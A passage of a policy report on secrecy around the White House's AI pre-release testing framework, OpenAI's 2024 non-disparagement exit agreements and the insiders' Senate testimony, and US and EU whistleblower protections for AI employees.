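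On September 9 more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. Its signatories argued that the government had a duty to share at least "the parameters of the process" (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). According to The Next Web, they also thought that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules, and that secrecy favoured the biggest laboratories while their competitors worked without seeing it.

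The October letter from two Democratic senators was mainly about industry influence. The concession on A/B testing makes it fair to ask about that influence, though it does not show that the companies got anything improper. Agencies routinely consult the businesses they deal with. In ordinary rule-making, however, an agency publishes its proposal and usually the comments on it, so competitors and critics can see who asked for what.

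None of these letters obliged the administration to release anything. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could not issue subpoenas on their own.

### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that brings cases against what it considers abuses of executive power, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued the White House cyber and science offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The organisation's reasons were that officials were deciding which companies could release products and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group sought an order for the unclassified material by September 30, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

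In a joint status report on September 15, the two sides agreed to narrow Protect Democracy's request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. GOLD EAGLE is a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order created.

The government responded on October 30 but released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presented this as a refusal despite the September agreement. The government may not have broken that agreement, because agreements at this stage of a lawsuit usually settle which records an agency will review and by when, and still let it claim exemptions.

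The government sent its letter with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index covers 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small site that follows AI disputes, goes through the index.

| Withheld records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
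|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest listed message naming trusted partners is from June 25, more than five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government was therefore approving who could have early access to powerful models while it was still working out the rules. The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms.

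### Three different reasons for secrecy

The exemptions protect separate interests, although people who defend or attack the secrecy often treat it as one thing. Classification protects national security, and the government can lift it. Trade-secret protection belongs mainly to companies, which can agree to disclosure. The privilege for internal deliberation protects frank advice to decision-makers, and the executive can waive it at any time. In August the White House official gave none of these reasons for keeping the framework private. By the end of October the government had invoked all three, though for different documents.

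**Classification.** Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. The government claims it for the framework and the messages about trusted partners, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, however, its own official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. Or the framework may contain a classified passage. The government would then normally have to release the rest, but it asserts in its letter that no part can reasonably be separated.

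The government also cites Exemption 3, which applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. The Act does not obviously cover a framework that the government wrote itself.

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The government claims it only for the messages about trusted partners, arguing that the names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. It does not claim the exemption for the framework, so its legal case for withholding the framework does not depend on the companies' trade secrets.

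Exemption 5 protects presidential communications, internal discussion before a decision, and legal advice. It fits the draft order well because the draft includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. The government identified this draft as the record covering the legal basis for the programmes, which suggests it found no separate final statement of that basis to release.

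Exemption 5 fits the framework less well. Courts generally do not let an agency use the deliberative process privilege to hide the rules it applies. The exemption is also meant for documents that stay inside the government, and officials had gone through the framework with several companies. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so it may be the government's better argument.

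Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. Judges can read the disputed pages in private before deciding, but they tend to defer to the executive on what would harm national security. Congress may be a faster route to the pages. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The president could still resist by claiming executive privilege.

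### The testing centre's independence

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small division of the Commerce Department that tests models for dangerous capabilities. It published its findings until the summer, and the framework would matter less to the public if it still did.

In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The framework was complete by August, but the centre was still not publishing in November, so the original reason no longer explains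 the halt very well.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

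In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account fits the October plan.

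Critics fear that political appointees could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. The public evidence does not show that anyone has done so, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice as long as the centre publishes nothing. Supporters of the move answer that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and more money, which it clearly needs. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The administration could keep this advantage while letting the centre publish again.

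The administration also reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British government testers until the United States had reviewed them. This could improve security, since a model could leak from any organisation with access to it, and a government may want to learn first what a new model can do. But the delay would make it harder to catch American mistakes before release, because a second team using different methods may find problems that the first one missed. Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its testing institute is much better funded than its American counterpart.

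Company auditors could substitute for public testing. In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The administration has reportedly set a deadline for hiring the external auditors. Even if the companies meet it, the public will not learn much unless the auditors can publish their conclusions. In its November report the Associated Press observed that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, and that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

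### Which parts could the government publish?

The White House has argued that some parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information. This argument is persuasive for the test tasks. A good test of hacking skill may use a real, unpatched software flaw or a technique that the NSA uses against foreign networks. Publishing the tasks would also spoil the test, because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model's score would then overstate its ability on new problems. Detailed results are also sensitive, because a report on how a model broke into a type of industrial controller would be useful to an attacker until the owners had fixed the flaw.

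The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. Publishing an exact score could help a developer keep a model just below it, and foreign governments might learn which capabilities worry American officials most. But a general description, for instance that the threshold concerns models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help, would reveal very little. It would also help companies, which want to know early whether a model they are developing will fall under the framework.

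Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide than it seems, because anyone trying to steal a powerful hacking tool could use the list to find organisations with early access to it. The government could instead publish the number of partners, their sectors and the criteria for choosing them, which would let outsiders look for favouritism without exposing any partner.

A foreign spy would learn almost nothing from the procedural terms: how long a review takes, who inside the government may use the model, how officials handle conflicts of interest, what a company can do if it disagrees, and which law authorises the framework. Publishing them would therefore probably do no harm. The same is true of disclosing that a company took part, as Altman chose to do about Astra. Summary findings should usually be publishable too, after a delay if necessary, since the Commerce Department's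 centre released assessments until June.

Details that are harmless on their own could reveal something sensitive when combined. If the government published the dates of every review, for example, observers might infer from a model's delayed release that the testers had found something serious. The government therefore has good reason to check the details together before publishing them, but only an unusually revealing combination would justify withholding all 60 pages.

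Total secrecy also makes the tests harder to improve. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. Outside researchers found that problem because they could examine the methods. If the government's tests have a similar flaw, only the few people cleared to see them can find it.

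## OpenAI's exit agreements and the first witnesses, 2024

Employees of an AI company can see problems unknown to the public and government testers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing most of what they had earned there. The company relied on private contracts rather than classification. Four months after the press exposed these contracts, two former OpenAI insiders answered senators' questions under oath.

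### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units, whose value rose with the company's. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people in the technology industry generally assume that the company cannot take it back after that. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so a researcher's vested units could be worth millions of dollars.

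The exit terms worked in several steps:

1. The documents governing the equity required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release normally just means giving up legal claims against the other party, so employees paid this requirement little attention.
2. The release that OpenAI gave them when they left went much further. It included a non-disparagement clause that lasted for the rest of their lives and made no exception for criticism that was true.
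3. The release was itself confidential. Even acknowledging that it existed was a violation, according to the Vox report that Willison (2024), a programmer, quoted on his blog.
4. Someone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose the vested units.

The money gave people a strong reason to sign, and because the name sounded harmless, they did not learn what signing required until they were leaving. The secrecy clause stopped them from warning colleagues who still worked there. It also meant the public could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaints or because she had signed.

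In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave employees seven days to sign the papers and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. One man hired a lawyer and declined to sign. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. He would therefore have kept units that he might never be able to sell.

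Many employers ask for a non-disparagement promise in return for severance pay. Severance is extra money, so an employee who refuses is no worse off. OpenAI was offering people something they had already earned, a practice that a California employment lawyer described to Vox as "egregious and unusual".

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

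If he signed, he would keep the $1.7 million but could never publicly criticise OpenAI or explain his silence. Speaking out later would put the same units at risk, so he could not sign and postpone the decision. Refusing would cost him most of his family's savings. He could then criticise the company, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted as an employee would still limit what he could disclose.

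Most people who received the papers signed them. Kokotajlo refused and publicly confirmed that he had given up his equity to do so. OpenAI could not enforce a secrecy clause he had never signed, so one person willing to lose his equity was enough to reveal the arrangement.

### The disclosure and OpenAI's retreat

Vox published its first report on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and should have.

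Four days later Vox published some of the documents. Altman had signed the papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity on April 10, 2023, and they included the power to cancel vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

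This makes it hard to describe the threat as an accident. Staff had also repeated it in emails to people who asked for more time, and one staff member told a departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book". None of this proves that Altman lied, because chief executives sign many long documents without studying every clause. His statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, since the company would not have to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signed.

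On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity despite his refusal. The company also released most former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

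Outsiders could not easily check who was now free to speak, because anyone still bound might be unable to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former staff, tried to get around this by removing people who reported that they had never signed or that OpenAI had released them. This method produces false alarms, since people may ignore such a list for other reasons.

Geoffrey Irving, the research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, said he had not signed. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, the nonprofit that would later investigate the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI had recently released her from an obligation not to criticise the company. She had been under that obligation while her job was to assess AI companies independently. There is no sign that it softened METR's work, but METR's readers could not have known about it.

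### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including the former OpenAI researchers Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The other six signed anonymously. All six were from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Deadline reported that some feared repercussions.

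The signatories argued that companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems and had little duty to tell anyone. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements limited them to complaining to the same companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not much help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, later gave senators the full text, which asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

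- **Criticism.** They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other financial benefits.
- **Anonymous reporting.** They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open discussion.** They would let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
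- **Confidential information.** They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee might decide too quickly that the other processes had failed and then publish something dangerous or valuable. To address this concern, the signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once a company had an adequate one. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

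The letter contained few new facts. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that, as some employees believed, Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first but later acknowledged an early test in India. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the charges might seem thin because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This is plausible, since the May release covered criticism but left the duty to protect confidential information in place. Outsiders cannot test it, however, because a person with damaging secrets and a person with only a general worry would have produced much the same letter.

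OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. According to The Decoder, it also had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline met part of the second principle, but a company-run hotline does not give employees a route to a regulator or an independent body. Altman sat on the committee, so an employee worried about his decisions might have had to trust him to help judge the complaint.

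### The complaint to the SEC

Also in June, whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. On July 1, their lawyers sent the SEC's chairman a follow-up letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public in mid-July. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, said OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from taking legitimate concerns to federal regulators.

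The whistleblowers' legal complaint was narrower than the Right to Warn letter. A 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person who reports a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule in several ways. They said some agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and some made employees give up the rewards that the law offers to successful whistleblowers.

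The SEC had already penalised companies for similar terms. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they confirmed that they had filed no complaints with the government. The same year a private energy company, Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that required employees to waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI therefore could not expect private ownership alone to exempt it from the rule.

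OpenAI answered that it wanted to protect employees' rights and had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to a German report, heise online's *OpenAI*. This did not fully answer the complaint, which also concerned confidentiality terms and rewards. On August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman about the agreements, concerned that they might keep employees from making protected disclosures (Grassley 2024). These are reports of wrongdoing or danger that employers cannot legally punish if employees make them in the right way.

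The outcome of the complaint is unclear. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said in July that the SEC had responded to it. But The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*), and the SEC did not comment. The SEC generally keeps its investigations private and often does not announce when it closes one. Without a published penalty or settlement, outsiders can't tell whether it rejected a complaint, never pursued it or dealt with it quietly.

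Even a victory would have helped only some of the people who had signed the Right to Warn letter. The SEC rule protects someone who reports that a company has misled its investors, so it does not clearly cover a report that a model is dangerous unless the company has told investors the model is safe.

### What the insiders told the Senate

On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a public hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned that February. Helen Toner had been on the board that fired Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and left it after he returned. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Richard Blumenthal, the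 Democratic chairman, swore them in.

Saunders testified about a security problem at OpenAI that outsiders could not have seen. He said that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put quick releases ahead of rigorous testing. When senators asked about incentives, he said the company would promise customers a release date and then decide how much safety work to do in the time left.

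He did not identify the weaknesses, say when they existed, name a release that OpenAI had tested badly or produce any documents. His warning about security was therefore useful to senators while giving a potential thief almost no help, but it was hard to verify without access to the company's records.

When asked earlier in 2024 why he had quit, Saunders answered "no comment". He later told the subcommittee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He also described the exit agreement and its secrecy clause. Before OpenAI backed down in May, anyone bound by the agreement would have broken it by describing it. The timing suggests that being released from these terms made a difference, although Saunders may have had other reasons for his earlier silence.

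Toner was much more guarded. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) has one sentence about what she learned on the board, that internal safeguards are fragile "when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, acknowledging that there were limits on what she could discuss. She replied with two incidents that the press had already reported (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

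In the first, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate on safety. This was apparently the episode behind Kokotajlo's complaint. In the second, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and employees worried that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time. Toner had already left OpenAI's board by then, so she did not witness this as a director.

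Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, pressed Toner on her statement earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She told him she would elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". She named the deployment safety board as one process she had been thinking of, but did not explain what Altman had said about it. Hawley moved on, and nobody ordered her to answer or offered to hear her in a closed session.

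Hawley then read from Altman's 2023 testimony, in which Altman had told senators that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and used outside experts. Toner agreed that one could accurately describe the company that way, but objected that such statements leave out who decides how much testing is enough and what pressures those people are under. Her answer shows how an executive's testimony can be accurate and still tell legislators very little.

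Toner did not say where her obligations came from. They probably arose from her duties as a director, since the standard exit agreement was for employees. OpenAI's release of former staff from their obligations would not necessarily have covered her.

Mitchell spoke mainly about the industry as a whole. In her opening statement she mentioned a well-known paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She did not mention that Google had fired her in 2021, when it accused her of taking confidential documents. Later she said she had had to work out for herself when whistleblowing would break a non-disclosure agreement. She said that when you consider whistleblowing, it is "you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers.

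She also withheld some information for a reason unrelated to any contract. When Blumenthal asked about images of child abuse in AI training data, she said there were ways to look for them, but she would not describe those methods in public because people with bad intentions might be watching. She offered to follow up privately.

Harris told the senators that the two safety teams he had worked on at Facebook and Meta no longer existed. He also said that at least two of the largest technology companies internally used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear and a company only has to outrun its slowest competitor. The metaphor showed an attitude toward regulators without exposing any technology. Like Saunders's account of release dates, it was the kind of information that a confidentiality agreement might cover and a legislator would want.

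Senators therefore learned much more about how companies made decisions than about particular failures. Contracts explain part of this, most clearly in Toner's case. The hearing's format probably mattered too, since each senator had five minutes at a time to question four witnesses and moved on quickly to deepfakes, privacy and China.

### How far the case for confidentiality goes

OpenAI apologised for its exit terms when they became public, so it never fully defended them. But the general case for confidentiality is strong. An AI company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars learning how to train a model, and a departing researcher can take much of that knowledge to a rival or a foreign government. Some of OpenAI's critics wanted it to keep secrets better. Saunders complained about weak security, and Jan Leike, who had led Saunders's team, said when he resigned that confidentiality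 was among the problems that deserved more of the company's attention.

This argument applies to some disclosures much better than to others.

| What a former employee reveals | What the company could lose | Is secrecy justified? |
|---|---|---|
| How it trains a model | Its lead over competitors | Yes |
| How to exploit an unrepaired security flaw | Control of its models | Yes, until it repairs the flaw |
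| That its security was once weak | Mostly reputation | Rarely |
| That a model failed a safety test | Reputation, sales and perhaps technical details | Only for the details |
| That its managers are reckless | Reputation | No |
| That it uses a secret exit agreement | Its hold over former employees | No |

A failed test is difficult to disclose because a full report might show a competitor how the model works, or show a criminal what it can help with. The employee can usually leave these details out and still warn people, but then the company can dismiss the warning as vague, as Platformer's reaction to the Right to Warn letter illustrates. So someone outside the company needs to see the evidence. Toner proposed independent auditors as a middle way between total secrecy and total transparency, because companies could show them confidential material without publishing it. Mitchell suggested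 that government staff could examine companies' systems under their own non-disclosure agreements.

A company could argue that it needs to restrict criticism because former employees sometimes have grudges or work for competitors, and it may be unable to rebut an unfair accusation without revealing confidential facts. This is a better argument than the one about technical secrets, but defamation law already gives the company a remedy for false statements of fact. A lifelong non-disparagement clause adds protection mainly against opinions and true statements, which the public needs to hear from insiders when a company is taking risks with other people's safety.

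The rule against mentioning the agreement was its least defensible part, because it protected no technical knowledge. It kept employees from learning what they would have to sign, and legislators from knowing that some of the experts they might consult were not free to criticise OpenAI.

### What the companies' agreements say in 2026

OpenAI used its lifelong non-disparagement clause before May 2024, when it promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Its public commitments are probably still the best guide to its position. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October it promised in its main safety policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns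 publicly or from revealing that the clause existed.

AI companies do not normally publish their exit agreements, so outsiders cannot confirm the exact wording that people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI sign in 2026, or whether senior staff negotiate different terms. Confidentiality agreements covering technical and commercial information remain standard in the industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to give them up.

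A signed release protects a former employee better than a published policy does, because the employee can show the release to a court, while the company can rewrite its policy when its management or commercial position changes. Some newer laws limit what a company may forbid employees to report, so employees no longer have to depend entirely on such promises.

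## Laws that let AI employees report dangers

Congress has protected American whistleblowers through many separate federal laws, often passed after a scandal in a particular industry. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of dangers as well as crimes, but only those made by government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that laws for private-sector workers generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing. The Right to Warn signatories had complained about the same gap.

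Before making a protected disclosure, someone at an AI company has to find out whether a law covers her and the information she has, and whom she may tell. She also needs to know what she can recover if the company punishes her, and whether she has already waived that right in a contract.

### Laws in force

**SEC Rule 21F-17**, which whistleblowers invoked against OpenAI in 2024, bans impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is the strongest of these laws against contracts that silence employees. The SEC can penalise a company for imposing such a contract even if nobody kept quiet because of it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule gives no remedy to someone who loses her job. The Dodd-Frank Act provides reinstatement and double back pay,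 but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have already reported to the SEC.

**Section 1833(b)** of the federal criminal code, which Congress added in 2016, gives a person immunity under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret suit. But the section does not expressly bar a claim for breach of contract, and it does not help someone the company fires.

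**California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026 and is the first of these laws written for developers of frontier models. It lets employees report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon or a model escaping human control. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, similar to the one requested in the Right to Warn letter.

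SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that a model failed a safety test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of suspected violations of law. SB 53 also does not mention contractors or former staff.

New York's Labor Law section 740, a general whistleblower law, may be more useful to many employees than laws written for AI. It protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes Congress and its individual members. They must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. Many AI researchers work in California, though, and would have trouble relying on New York law.

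**The European Union's Whistleblower Directive** of 2019 protects the widest range of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People can report a breach directly to a public authority, and if their employer then punishes them, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Each member state implements the directive through its own laws, so the remedies vary. An American company that sells a model in Europe must obey the AI Act, but an employee it fires in San Francisco may not be covered by a European country's employment protections.

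### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced this bipartisan bill in May 2025, a year after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. It would let current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the industry report violations of federal law involving AI, or security weaknesses that might allow someone to steal the technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law.

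*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) compares the bill with best practice in other whistleblower laws. Its criticisms come from people whose organisations support the bill. The paper praises the bill's standard of proof, under which an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliating. The paper cites the case of an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

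The main weakness Gitau and colleagues find is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The wording may be meant to stop employees from reporting problems that managers are already fixing. But the employee and the company often disagree about whether managers are fixing a problem properly, and courts could take years to settle what the phrase means.

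The bill also leaves some uncertainty about:

- **Equity.** The bill offers double back pay but does not say whether this includes shares. Self-reported figures put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.
- **Outside testers.** Staff of an independent organisation that examines a company's models are not the company's employees or contractors, so the bill may not protect them if they report what they find.
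- **Foreign staff.** An employee on a work visa could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job, and the bill does not mention immigration status.
- **Fear of being sued.** The bill would prevent a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a protected report, but not from writing a broad one that frightens people out of reporting. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule on this point.

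In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still arguing at the end of November over what to put in the final defence bill. Unless Congress passes the protections before the new members take office on January 3, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

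In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that the protections could win supermajorities in the new Congress, though he is not certain. A two-thirds vote in each chamber could override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules.

### The broader AI bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its whistleblower protections covered the whole industry, although most of its safety duties applied only to large developers, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills to suit the committee system, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They put the main safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced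 on July 23.

That version left out the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the July bill created a confidential channel for anyone to report a safety incident to the Commerce Department. However, the bill would not have stopped a company from firing an employee for using the channel. The sponsors' summary also listed SB 53 among the state laws that the bill would override, so some employees might have had less protection than before.

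Because of this risk, a coalition of whistleblower groups, in a letter posted by Transparency International U.S. (2025), supported Grassley's bill but opposed trading it for a federal override of state AI laws. By December 2026 the risk had receded. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had written a discussion draft of a new bill, the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had proposed another, the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That regulator would be a natural place for employees to take warnings, but they would still need a separate clause to protect their jobs.

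Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would protect whistleblowers at the largest developers. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A proposal by Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. It was still a proposal at the council's hearing on October 5, which The Business Times covered in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The SEC already pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. A reward can make up for a lost career, which back pay may not. But the reward depends on a fine, so it would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

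The table compares the laws in force with Grassley's bill as of early December 2026.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation | Can a contract waive it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual, including former staff and contractors | Possible securities violations | The SEC | SEC penalties; reinstatement and double back pay under Dodd-Frank | No | In force since 2011 |
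| Section 1833(b) | Any individual | Trade secrets that show a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; courts, under seal | None; immunity from trade-secret claims only | Not stated | In force since 2016 |
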